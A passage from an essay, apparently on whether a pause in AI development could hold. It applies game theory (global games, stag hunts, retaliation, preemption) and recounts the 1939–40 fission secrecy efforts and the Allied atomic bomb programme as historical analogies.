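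But a complete collapse needs a sequence of thresholds without gaps, and a randomly drawn group often has a gap. Granovetter draws crowds of 100 at random from a city where thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 99. In 37% of the crowds nobody has a threshold of 0, so no riot starts. In another 14% one person starts to riot and nobody else has a threshold low enough to join.

Who goes first also matters. Granovetter considers people who give twice as much weight to what their friends do as to what strangers do. A developer may similarly ignore a breach by a competitor that is far behind but respond at once to one by its closest rival.

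### Why doubt is self-fulfilling

Parties may act on what they expect as well as on what they see. Suppose each of five parties has a 1% monthly chance of defecting if it thinks the pause will probably last a year, and a 6% chance if it thinks the pause will probably fail. The pause then has a 55% chance of lasting the year if all five are confident, and a 2% chance if all five are doubtful. Either belief is correct once everyone holds it, so a rumour that spreads doubt could end the pause even if the technology is no more dangerous and nobody wants to win any more than before.

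In a game from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), expectations can decide the outcome over a wide range of risks. Each party develops AI either safely or unsafely throughout. A safe party gets 59 if its rival is safe and 5.4 if its rival is unsafe. An unsafe party gets 121.6 beside a safe rival and 68 beside an unsafe one, unless it loses everything, which happens with probability p. If p is between about 52% and 92%, it is an equilibrium for both parties to be safe and also for both to be unsafe. These payoffs imply that a party needs to be 68% confident that its rival will be safe before choosing safety itself when p is 60%, and 19% confident when p is 80%. The risks have to be this high partly because the worst outcome in the game is getting nothing, whereas a real disaster could be far worse than losing.

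The theory of global games tries to explain which equilibrium the parties will reach by dropping the assumption that they know the payoffs exactly. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Van Damme and Carlsson, 1993), each of two players sees the payoffs with a small random error. As the errors shrink towards zero, rational players have to choose the risk-dominant equilibrium. For two similar parties, this means they pause only if the required confidence is below 50%.

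*Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) gives an investment example that also fits a pause. Racing is worth 0. Pausing is worth θ if the other party pauses and θ − 1 if it races. If both parties know that θ is between 0 and 1, it is an equilibrium for both to pause, and also for both to race. But suppose each party has only its own slightly inaccurate estimate of θ.

A party whose estimate is below 0 races whatever it expects of its rival. A party whose estimate is just above 0 thinks there is nearly an even chance that its rival's estimate is below 0, in which case the rival will race. Pausing is then worth about −0.5 to it, so it races too. A party with a slightly higher estimate then also has reason to race, and the same reasoning continues up to 0.5. A party whose estimate is above 1 always pauses, and similar reasoning works down from there to 0.5. The only rational rule is therefore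 to pause if the estimate is above 0.5 and race if it is below, however small the errors in the estimates are.

*Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) shows that the condition becomes much stricter as the number of parties grows. Suppose racing is always worth x, while pausing is worth 1 if all n parties pause and nothing otherwise. A party on the borderline between racing and pausing should treat every number of other parties pausing, from 0 to n − 1, as equally likely. Pausing is worthwhile in only one of these n cases, when all the others pause, so the party pauses only if x is below 1/n. That limit is 0.5 for two parties and 0.1 for ten, so ten parties could all race even if each thought a mutual pause was five times as good as racing.

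This is one of the strongest theoretical reasons to expect a large pause to collapse, but other theories give different limits. Van Damme and Carlsson compare their method with three others, whose formulas imply limits of 0.5, 0.18 and 0.002 for ten parties. All four methods agree when there are only two parties.

Independent lapses may do less harm to a pause than shared uncertainty about whether it is worth keeping. Van Damme and Carlsson also consider hunters who each have an independent chance ε of being distracted by a passing hare. The rest can still cooperate as long as (1 − ε)^(n − 1) is at least x. With ten hunters and x at 0.5, this requires ε to be below about 7%. When the hunters instead have slightly different estimates of how many hares there are, they all give up the stag at the same value of x.

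People hesitate in such games. Van Damme and Carlsson describe a bet that pays $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet and costs $90,000 if the stranger declines. Both people would gain if both accepted, but Van Damme and Carlsson think many would hesitate even after talking to each other. They also cite experiments in which players often failed to reach the outcome that was best for everyone.

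Public information can strongly affect what parties expect. Morris and Shin observe that financial markets often react strongly when central bankers state the obvious, because each trader learns that all the others have heard it. A public report that every laboratory has stopped work might therefore do more for a pause than the same assurance given privately to each party, and a public accusation of cheating might do more damage than a private one.

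### Whether the threat of retaliation is enough

Parties to a pause can decide again each month whether to keep it. Suppose they pause until someone defects and then race for ever. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value of a payoff next month compared with the same payoff now. With the payoffs R for a mutual pause, T for breaking it alone and P for a mutual race, a party can expect:

- if it keeps the pause: R / (1 − δ)
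- if it breaks the pause: T + δP / (1 − δ)

Keeping the pause is at least as good when

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

If T, R and P are 5, 3 and 1, the limit is 2/4, or 0.5. So even in a prisoner's dilemma, two parties can keep a pause if each values next month's payoff at least half as much as this month's.

Slow detection makes a pause harder to sustain. If the other party takes k months to notice a breach and respond, the defector gets T in each of those months, so δ^k has to reach the same limit. With these payoffs, δ must be at least 0.89 if detection takes six months and 0.94 if it takes a year.

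The threat of retaliation also fails to deter if the first winner ends the game. Suppose a defector has a chance w of winning outright before its rival can respond, and a winner gets 5 every month from then on. If δ is 0.9, a party does better by breaking the pause once w is above 44%. Even a party that cared about the future as much as the present would break it if w were above 50%. If victory is certain, the rival never gets to retaliate, so a party keeps the pause only if R is at least as large as T.

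To respond quickly, a state must therefore be able to resume work as well as detect a breach. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) raises this problem for agreements that states enforce by building restrictions into their AI chips. If one state has secretly learned to defeat the restrictions, it can build a lead during the time the other may need to disable them on its own chips. An agreement that both sides can abandon immediately may be more stable because it leaves less to gain by defecting first.

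*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI companies that can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a constant rate. If the leading company's system gets ahead of safety research, there is a risk of a disaster that permanently ends both companies' profits. This risk lasts until safety research catches up, even if the companies pause.

The companies race when the risk of disaster is low. When it is high, they can sustain a slower pace but not a permanent race. In between, both are equilibria, so the outcome again depends on what each company expects the other to do. Suppose the profits of two equal companies grow by 20% a year if both race, and safety research advances half as fast as racing companies do. If they slow down to match it, their profits grow by 10% a year. Slowing down is better for both only if the effective risk of disaster from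 racing is above about 10% a year, and even then each has to resist the temptation to get ahead. Fudenberg and Koh count only lost profits, so a company that also cared about the harm to everyone else would be more willing to slow down.

In the cooperative equilibrium, a company that is behind races until it catches up, while the leader eventually stops and waits for its rival or for safety research. Once they are level, both pause, unless they are already so far ahead of safety research that both race. A pause may therefore need to begin before the danger is too great. It is also harder to sustain if companies can hide their latest systems for some time, because a defector can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

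### Why a known end date is a problem

In a prisoner's dilemma, the threat of retaliation also fails if both parties know which month will be the last. The pause then unravels from that month back to the start, as in the repeated version of the RAND model.

The argument does not apply to a stag hunt, because a party that expects its rival to pause in the last month does best by pausing too. It also does not apply if the parties never know which month is the last. If the pause has a 5% chance of ending after each month and δ is 0.99, the effective discount factor is 0.99 × 0.95, or about 0.94, which is well above 0.5. A pause that lasts until the tests are complete is therefore safer than one that lasts until 31 December, unless the parties can see that the tests are nearly finished.

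Rivals also care about their position when the pause ends. In the first example of the two fuel companies, the first seller earned 100 million, a latecomer earned 10 million, and each company earned 40 million if they started together. Suppose each month of tests the first seller skips costs it 15 million. If Birch waits until the end of the pause, Alder can earn 85 million instead of 40 million by starting a month early. Birch would rather start two months early and earn 70 million than come second, so Alder has to start even earlier. This continues until the first company starts six months early and earns only 10 million, the same as the latecomer, whereas each would have earned 40 million if both had waited.

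*Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) shows that the threat of preemption has this effect when two companies are choosing when to adopt a technology, although the result need not hold with more than two. It also shows that adopting late together can be an equilibrium if the gain from preemption is small enough. In the fuel example, both companies could wait if the first seller could never earn more than 40 million.

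*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, shows that in some patent races an arbitrarily small head start is enough to make the other companies give up. This depends on whether a company that is behind can leapfrog the leader. If it can, a party that breaks a pause a few weeks early may gain little.

### Why a pause may last longer than the formula suggests

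The survival formula assumes that each party decides independently, but the parties may break a pause for the same reason. Suppose five parties each have a 3% monthly chance of defecting, but only because of events, such as a war, that make all five defect at once. The chance of completing a year is then 69% rather than 16%. Uncertainty about h has a similar effect. If h is equally likely to be 0 or 6% for all five parties, the chance of completing a year is 51%, although h still averages 3%. But when one party's defection makes the others more likely to defect, several may follow the first, as in Granovetter's riots.

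A pause can also survive one breach. With ten parties and h at 1%, the chance that nobody defects within a year is 30%, but the chance that at most one party defects is 68%, and the chance that at most two do is 90%. Tolerating a breach also makes the others more willing to pause. In van Damme and Carlsson's model with ten parties, the highest value of racing (x) at which they will still pause is 0.1 if the pause needs all ten, 0.2 if it needs nine and 0.5 if it needs six. But ignoring a breach is probably safe only if the defector is far behind or can be stopped in time.

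The parties can also lower h by making defection less attractive. They can detect it faster, keep the end date uncertain, or pay a party that is tempted to leave. Suppose nine parties would each lose 1 a month if the pause collapsed, while the tenth would gain 2 a month by breaking it. If each of the nine pays the tenth 0.25 a month to stay, it gets 2.25 and everyone is better off than if the pause collapsed. Such payments may encourage other parties to threaten to leave, and they cannot match the expected gain of a party that thinks winning would let it dominate the world.

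A few historical cases cannot show how large h usually is. If five parties each had a 5% chance of defecting every month, they would still complete a one-year pause about one time in twenty, so a single success does not prove that the parties were reliable. Even with a monthly chance of only 1% each, they would fail 45% of the time.

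## The physicists' attempt to keep fission research secret, 1939 to 1940

In early 1939 a few physicists in the United States tried to arrange a pause in publishing results about uranium. They meant to continue the research and share the results among friendly laboratories while keeping them from Germany. The attempt collapsed in about ten weeks, but a second one succeeded in 1940.

### Szilard's proposal

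Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi persecution, had worried about nuclear weapons since 1933. He had realised that if a neutron, one of the particles in an atom's nucleus, could break up a nucleus and free two more neutrons, a chain reaction might follow and release enormous energy. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves.

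According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), leading British physicists thought a chain reaction was unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms Szilard then had in mind. They also disliked secrecy and suspected that he wanted to make money from his patent. Szilard predicted that action would seem premature to many people "until it will be too late to take any action".

In January 1939 Szilard learned that two chemists in Germany, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, had split uranium with neutrons, a process called fission. If fission released enough new neutrons, a bomb might be possible. Szilard, now in New York, asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep the subject secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" In Szilard's reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Fermi explains that a chain reaction was only a remote possibility,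 perhaps 10%. Their colleague Isidor Rabi objected that 10% is not remote if it means "that we may die of it".

Fermi's view was the more common one. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) found in *Nuclear Fission* that the possibility of a bomb was common knowledge in 1939, but that nuclear physicists thought the bomb was a matter for the next generation.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris that physicists in New York were discussing whether to withhold results on neutrons from fission, and that he would cable if they decided to. He called the letter merely a precaution. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie, mentioning his own work on fission but not secrecy. No cable came for weeks, so Joliot-Curie and his collaborators, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski, assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. In mid-March they reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

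The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing. Szilard and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons on 3 March, and Fermi's team confirmed the result by another method. Both teams sent papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, then pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi disagreed but went along with the majority.

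When news of the French note arrived, Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons released per fission, which largely determines whether a chain reaction is possible. He also thought that continued American silence would force Joliot-Curie to join it, because the Americans could read French results while the French could not read American ones. They left the decision to George Pegram, the head of the physics department.

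On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré and a friend of Halban, cabled the full proposal to Paris. Authors would still send their papers to journals, which would record the date but delay printing until publication was safe. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately.

Most of those approached agreed. In Britain, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promised support, and the organisers expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington promised to withhold future papers. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion or that secrecy would work, but he drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to consult him before publishing. John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, also helped. The organisers now mainly needed the French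 to agree.

### Joliot-Curie's refusal

The French answered around 5 April that the proposal was "very reasonable" but too late, because the American press had reported in February on related work by Richard Roberts at the Carnegie Institution. Szilard replied that Roberts had seen only a few delayed neutrons, which were harmless, and that his group had agreed to cooperate. Joliot-Curie cabled back that he favoured publishing at once. On 7 April his team sent *Nature* an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true value is about 2.5), and the journal published it on 22 April.

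Joliot-Curie explained his decision in a letter of 19 April. He wrote that he had been one of the first to understand Szilard's reasons and had found the decision very awkward, but that scientific journals and newspapers in France and abroad had already explained how much energy fission might release. He accepted an agreement in principle, provided it covered every laboratory likely to work on the question.

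He called the press reports his only reasons. His colleagues later remembered several more, which Weart collected:

- Joliot-Curie believed in open science and the international fellowship of scientists.
- The French expected rivals to publish first if they held back, and then they might struggle to raise money for nuclear power.
- They knew of only two backers in New York, both refugees on the edge of the Columbia group, and would have taken a letter from Fermi or Bohr more seriously.
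- They doubted that manuscripts circulating in four countries could be kept from Germany and the Soviet Union, whose scientists already understood the importance of chain reactions.

They also thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all. They were right about the bomb physicists then imagined, which would have needed tons of natural uranium. Nobody had yet seriously considered separating U-235, the rare form of uranium that made a practical bomb possible.

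Pegram soon decided that the Americans should publish too. According to Szilard, Pegram was partly influenced by Rabi, who had learned that Maurice Goldhaber in Illinois knew the Columbia results and concluded that they had leaked. Szilard himself had told Goldhaber, who had promised to keep them secret. The Columbia papers appeared on 15 April.

### Why the agreement failed

Weart found that only the Paris and Columbia groups were doing this kind of experiment, though the French thought scientists everywhere were working on the question. Had the French known that they had to trust only one rival, they would have had more reason to expect the agreement to hold.

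Both groups also reacted to breaches that had not happened. The French thought the Americans had already published the essential result, and Rabi thought it had leaked to Illinois. A press release on 16 March made matters worse by describing the French discovery as a confirmation of Roberts's work. Szilard might have prevented some of this by sending a firm proposal in February, with Fermi's support, instead of a letter saying that a cable might follow.

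For Joliot-Curie, the first-mover advantage was the credit for making a discovery first and the money that might come with it. Recording the date of each paper protected his claim in principle, but he would still have had to wait for public credit while raising funds for reactors. He would lose a sure gain if he kept quiet and others published, while silence by everyone would reduce the risk of a bomb he thought remote. He therefore needed to be very confident that others would keep quiet, and he had little reason to trust a pact without precedent. His support for an agreement covering every laboratory suggests that he saw a stag hunt, in which he would prefer to keep quiet if everyone else did, though he may also have been politely refusing Szilard.

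Nobody could punish a laboratory for publishing. The closest thing to a penalty was Szilard's plan to withhold American results from the French for as long as the French kept publishing. The plan might have worked, because Joliot-Curie wanted to know what his rivals had found, but it required Fermi's team to stay silent while the French took the credit. The Americans gave up before they could learn whether it would work.

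Even a complete agreement would have left out Germany, which had capable physicists of its own. But the French experiment was difficult and needed a strong source of neutrons, so silence might have delayed the Germans by some months, though probably not much longer.

### What the publications set off

The April paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain George Thomson decided to warn the government and began experiments with uranium. In Germany Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, while Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the war ministry. Weart concludes that the French results led to officially supported research in both countries, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

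The dates make part of this doubtful. Joos wrote on 22 April, the day the second French paper appeared, so he was more likely responding to the note of mid-March. A French acceptance of Weisskopf's proposal would have come too late to stop that note. Harteck and Groth wrote on 24 April, so the second paper had little time to influence them either. Harteck said after the war that he had written because scientific research had so little support. The need for money thus encouraged physicists on both sides to publicise fission.

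In July Szilard wrote to Joliot-Curie that nobody had yet raised "the really dangerous questions". He hoped it might be possible to halt some kinds of publication later, as "a sort of second line of defense".

### How censorship succeeded in 1940

When war began in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. American scientists kept publishing because their country was still neutral. Szilard asked the US government's new Uranium Committee to deal with secrecy, but in April 1940 an admiral at one of its meetings suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

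In February, Szilard had already sent the *Physical Review* a paper arguing that a reactor made of uranium and graphite would probably work, and had asked the editor to delay publishing it. He also used the paper to put pressure on the government, letting the White House know through Albert Einstein that it would appear unless someone intervened. He feared both that Germany would learn too much and that American research was moving too slowly.

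In late May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that could also undergo fission. The element was plutonium, later used in the Nagasaki bomb. Szilard persuaded Turner to delay publication by telling him that Szilard's own paper was secret, which falsely implied that an official policy existed.

On 15 June the *Physical Review* published another clue to plutonium, a letter in which Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, at Berkeley, reported making neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium. The two had not seen the connection with fission. Physicists as far away as Britain protested against the letter's publication.

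By then Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had begun to organise a more reliable system. He sat on a committee of the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences, and became chairman of a new subcommittee on uranium publications. He asked journal editors to send it every paper on fission. Members read the papers by post, released those they thought harmless and circulated the others to a limited number of researchers. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and a note acknowledging their authors' public spirit. Within a few weeks the scheme covered all American fission research. Glenn Seaborg's team, which discovered plutonium later that winter, sent its findings to the *Physical Review* but withheld the details until after the war, as Bernstein notes in *Secrets*.

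Breit could control publication through the journals because nearly all important American physics papers passed through Tate's office. But Tate had also supported the 1939 attempt, so his help cannot alone explain why Breit succeeded where that attempt failed. Breit's plan also needed no agreement from Paris, where wartime secrecy had already stopped the Americans' closest competitors from publishing. An American who delayed a paper was therefore less likely to lose credit to a foreign rival. Breit also had an official position that Szilard lacked.

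The war had also changed opinions. As German troops were defeating France, Ernest Lawrence, head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier but now felt that the country was "essentially on a war basis". Fermi was slower to change his mind. He had lost his temper that spring when Szilard asked him to withhold a measurement, though he complied when Pegram asked too.

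The physicists gave up publishing, which was much easier than giving up the research. Their success is good evidence that scientists can keep a shared secret from an enemy, but weaker evidence that rivals can agree to stop work.

### Whether withholding the graphite result misled Germany

The measurement Fermi withheld showed that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. Graphite, a form of carbon, could therefore serve as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor so that they cause more fissions. German physicists made their own measurements later in 1940 and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbs too many. They turned instead to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never obtained enough of it. Weart suggests that publishing Fermi's result might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

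The secrecy removed an easy way for the Germans to discover their mistake, though it did not cause the mistake. How much difference this made depends on whether they could have found the error themselves. Boron and cadmium absorb neutrons strongly, so traces of them can make graphite seem unsuitable. Rider Institute's *Forgotten Creators* (2025) lists German reports from 1940 and 1941 on detecting these impurities and producing extremely pure carbon. The titles suggest that some Germans suspected the problem, but not that they solved it or persuaded anyone to return to graphite.

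Secrecy also hurt the Allies. British scientists followed the French refugees in preferring deuterium and thought carbon an unlikely choice, a view that Fermi's unpublished result might have corrected.

Katja Grace examined Szilard's efforts for MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), she concluded that they probably slowed the German project but may have made little difference, because that project fell far behind for unrelated reasons. *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013) reproduces a conversation from August 1945 in which the German physicist Walter Gerlach, then held in England, said his side had known "absolutely nothing" about enemy uranium research. His remark fits the view that secrecy worked, but he was describing the whole war, including years of military secrecy that owed little to Breit's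 committee.

### Whether silence alerted the Soviet Union

When scientists suddenly stop publishing on a subject, that can itself reveal information. As the story is usually told, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed in 1942 that papers on fission had disappeared from American and British journals, concluded that physicists in those countries were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

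Szilard had reacted similarly to secrecy. In January 1939 he saw a telegram stating that Joliot-Curie's experiments were secret, and guessed that they concerned fission. In April 1940 he drafted letters asking Joliot-Curie to reconsider publication, and mentioned reports that Germany was suppressing papers on uranium and continuing the work in secret.

But Soviet scientists were already studying fission before Flyorov noticed the silence. Igor Kurchatov and others had written to the Soviet Academy of Sciences about uranium in 1939, and by early 1940 Soviet groups had worked out that a reactor was possible with a suitable moderator. Flyorov could infer from the silence only that other countries were probably taking a bomb seriously, and by then Soviet spies were also reporting on British research. His letter may have added urgency, but the silence is unlikely to have started the Soviet programme.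 Breit's committee made the gap less obvious by letting harmless papers through, though an attentive reader could still notice which names were missing.

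## The Allied atomic bomb programme, 1940 to 1945

No government agreed to pause work on the atomic bomb during the Second World War, so the Allied programme is not a case of a broken pause. It shows how strong the incentive to proceed can be when a rival may be ahead and its progress is unknown to the other side. Many of the best-known stories about the programme come from memoirs and interviews of later decades, and some fit poorly with wartime documents.

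### Fear of a German monopoly

On 2 August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that he and Szilard had prepared. Einstein warned that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible, and noted that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. He asked the government to keep in closer contact with the physicists and help speed up their experiments. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Roosevelt told the man who delivered the letter that the aim was "to see the Nazis don't blow us up". He set up the Uranium Committee, whose first grant was only $6,000.

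In the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, Frisch and Peierls (1940), two refugee physicists in Birmingham, made the case for building a bomb. They estimated that about a pound of U-235 would make a bomb as powerful as 1,000 tons of dynamite. Because no shelter could protect people from it, they argued, the best reply to a German bomb would be the threat to use a similar one. But separating the uranium would take several months even if everything went well, so once Britain knew that Germany had the bomb, they wrote, "it would obviously be too late to start production".

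Frisch and Peierls had no information that anyone in Germany had thought of building an atomic bomb. They also doubted that Britain would want to use one, because it would kill large numbers of civilians. But they argued that even the possibility of a German bomb was reason enough to start work, since Britain would not have time to build its own once Germany had one. They believed that waiting for proof was also risky, because a separation plant could be small enough to escape notice.

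By this reasoning, a country should refrain from building a bomb only if it is very confident that its rival will too. Suppose the Allies value the outcomes at 0 if neither side builds a bomb, −2 if only the Allies do, −10 if both do and −100 if only Germany does. These numbers are invented, but they represent a party that wants the bomb purely as a deterrent. To refrain, it would need to be at least 90 / (90 + 2), or about 98%, confident that Germany would not build one.

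The British government asked a group of scientists, the MAUD Committee (1941), to examine the idea of an atomic bomb. They reported that they had begun "with more skepticism than belief", but now expected a bomb to lead to "decisive results in the war". They estimated that a plant costing about £5 million could make enough U-235 for three bombs a month, and that the material for the first could be ready by the end of 1943. They knew that Germany had gone to great trouble to obtain heavy water. They thought heavy water was of little use for a bomb, but warned that any capable physicist would probably think of the method they had chosen.

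The committee also gave a reason unrelated to Germany. Even if the war ended before the bomb was ready, the work would not be wasted, since "no nation would care to risk being caught without" such a weapon.

The committee's estimate of £5 million for a plant was far too low. According to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, the American plant that used the recommended method cost $512 million, about 25 times the British figure at the wartime exchange rate. The mistake made the race look closer than it was, because Germany could easily have afforded a £5 million plant and might have been able to hide one.

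### The American decision

Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, described the British findings to Roosevelt on 9 October 1941. Roosevelt gave him a tentative go-ahead, according to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*. The British report had also reminded the Americans that Germany had a head start. *The Manhattan Project* recounts that German scientists had discovered fission almost three years earlier, and that much of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute in Berlin had worked on uranium since spring 1940.

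The Americans were thinking about attack as well as deterrence. That autumn, a National Academy of Sciences committee estimated in a report to Bush that one to ten tons of U-235 would be enough to devastate Germany's military and industrial targets. The National Security Archive has published the report.

Nobody had yet tried hard to discover what Germany was doing. On 9 March 1942, Bush told Roosevelt that the United States might be in a race, but that he had "no indication of the status of the enemy program" and had taken no definite steps to find out (Bush, 1942, *Bush's Letter to Roosevelt*).

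His deputy, James Conant, judged Germany's likely progress by what the Americans had achieved. In the spring of 1942 he argued that the Germans had started in 1939 with the same facts and still had plenty of good scientists, so they might be as much as a year ahead. "Three months' delay might be fatal", he wrote, because a dozen bombs on England might make an invasion possible (quoted in Hershberg, *Conant & the Bomb*). He also had some evidence, which included a British report that Germany had seized a ton of heavy water, as well as intercepted messages in which Germany asked its agents in America about atomic weapons.

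Conant also argued that Germany would probably succeed eventually, since several ways of making a bomb now seemed likely to work. By this logic, every American success was a reason to fear that Germany would succeed too. Arthur Compton, who led the plutonium research in Chicago, wrote to Bush on 22 June that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Compton was probably sincere, but he was also asking for more support for his own work.

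Four methods of producing material for a bomb looked promising, and Conant recommended pursuing them all because he could not tell which would be fastest. He conceded that haste would matter less if the military thought one or two dozen bombs would merely supplement other weapons. Bush copied Conant's views into his report to Roosevelt, who approved the plan on 17 June 1942 after asking whether Bush had the money.

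The army took over that summer, and in September it put General Leslie Groves in charge of what became the Manhattan Project. Wellerstein (2013) finds in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* that it had 125,310 employees at its peak in mid-1944, and estimates that about 485,000 people, or one American in 250, had worked on it by August 1945. By the end of that year the project had cost $1.89 billion. Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which separated uranium, took 63% of the money, and the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State took 21%. Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bombs, took only 4%.

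The bomb programme cost less than 1% of what the United States spent on the war. For a government that feared defeat, spending that money on a bomb it turned out not to need was a small loss compared with letting Germany become the only country to have one.

### What Germany was doing

The German army had started its own uranium project in September 1939. The historian Mark Walker describes a few dozen scientists who studied ways of separating uranium and experimented with model reactors. They made modest progress. While Germany was winning the war, it had no obvious need for a new weapon. When the invasion of the Soviet Union stalled in late 1941, the army's weapons office reviewed the project, concluded that it could not affect the war's outcome, and handed it to a civilian research council.

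Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, reconsidered whether to pursue a bomb in June 1942. Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading physicist, was sceptical, and the Germans gave up the idea, according to the Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb*. Germany thus decided against an industrial effort in the same month that Roosevelt approved one. Walker judges that the two projects had achieved similar results until then.

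The German scientists kept their funding, and with it their exemption from fighting at the front. Heisenberg had told officials that U-235 and plutonium would make explosives of "utterly unimaginable effect". He argued that Germany should continue its research because the Americans were probably doing the same, though he did not promise a bomb in time for the war. Scientists on both sides used the possibility of an enemy bomb to win support.

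In *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) use the costs and timetable of the Manhattan Project to estimate what Germany could have achieved. A uranium bomb was beyond Germany's means. It might have had a few plutonium bombs in 1944, but only if it had begun a determined, well-organised project by about mid-1940, and even then the chance was small. Germany's whole uranium project cost about 10 million marks, or $4 million at the 1940 exchange rate. One Oak Ridge plant spent almost twice as much on electricity alone. Germany spent 2 billion marks on the V-2 rocket, so it could pay for a very large weapons programme when it chose to.

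Historians disagree about how hard Germany tried to build an atomic bomb. Walker (1990), in *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb*, calls the German work a nuclear weapons programme whose scientists knew what they were doing. Popp and colleagues reply that Germany never started a bomb programme, because nobody there worked out how a bomb would function, which Frisch and Peierls had done in Britain, and no official asked for such a study.

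Each side can cite good evidence. *A Lecture on Bomb Physics* (Heisenberg and Cassidy, 1995) reproduces a talk from February 1942 in which Heisenberg explained the basics of how to obtain material for a bomb. But in August 1945, British intelligence secretly recorded ten captured German scientists, and their reactions to Hiroshima showed how little they knew about bombs. They probably knew which materials would explode but had not worked out how much they needed or how to set it off. In any case, Walker agrees with Popp and colleagues that Germany never made the industrial effort a bomb required.

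Heisenberg later claimed to have attempted something like a pause. In September 1941 he and his colleague Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker visited Niels Bohr in occupied Copenhagen. After the war they claimed they had wanted Bohr to help persuade Allied physicists not to build a bomb, so that physicists on both sides would refuse together. Walker calls this a legend and thinks Heisenberg told Bohr that Germany was working on atomic bombs in the hope of learning how far the Americans had got. Even a sincere offer would have been worth little, because Heisenberg could not commit his government and Bohr had no way to check what German laboratories were doing.

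### What the Allies learned, and when

Groves did not appoint a group to gather intelligence on the German project until late 1943, more than a year after Roosevelt had approved full production. The British had better sources, including Paul Rosbaud, an Austrian chemist who worked for a scientific publisher in Germany. They could easily follow Heisenberg's movements and saw no sign of large factories. By the end of 1943 they had concluded that the German project was making no real progress.

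On 17 January 1944 Groves wrote to Field Marshal John Dill, the senior British officer in Washington, that he agreed a German bomb was unlikely, but that Germany seemed to have enough uranium and its scientists had taken an early interest in the subject. Until someone could explain these facts away, he wrote, "we cannot afford to accept it as a final conclusion".

Senior American officials had begun to worry less about the enemy by mid-1944. In February Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told a few members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race with the enemy to build the bomb. In June he told some of the same men that it had been in a serious race at the beginning.

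The strongest evidence that Germany was not close to a bomb came from Alsos, a mission of soldiers and scientists that followed the Allied armies into Europe to investigate German research. In November 1944 it reached Strasbourg, where Weizsäcker had been a professor, and searched the papers he had left. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, wrote in his 1947 book that the papers showed Germany "had no atom bomb and was not likely to have one" soon. Alsos later captured scientists, seized uranium and about 400 secret reports, and found no trace of even the first stages of a bomb. Groves appears to have remained unconvinced until the spring of 1945.

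Groves had a point, since failing to find a factory does not prove that there is none. But by 1944 his own project had shown how large such a factory had to be. Before this was known, Frisch and Peierls could reasonably imagine a hidden plant, but Groves could do so only by assuming that the Germans had found a much easier method than any the Allies knew.

### Why the work went on

By the time Alsos reached Strasbourg, American leaders were already considering using the bomb on Japan. In May 1943 the committee that supervised Groves discussed where to drop the first bomb, and favoured a Japanese fleet at Truk in the Pacific. One reason was that the Japanese would learn less than the Germans from a bomb that failed to explode. In June, Bush told Roosevelt that the emphasis of the programme "would shift" if they meant to use the bomb on Japan. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed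 that, after careful thought, they might use it on the Japanese.

Fear of a Japanese bomb had little to do with this. According to the CERN Courier, it was common knowledge at Los Alamos that Japan lacked the resources to build one. A weapon that might end the war was worth having whether or not anyone else had it, so no assurance about a rival could remove that reason for building it.

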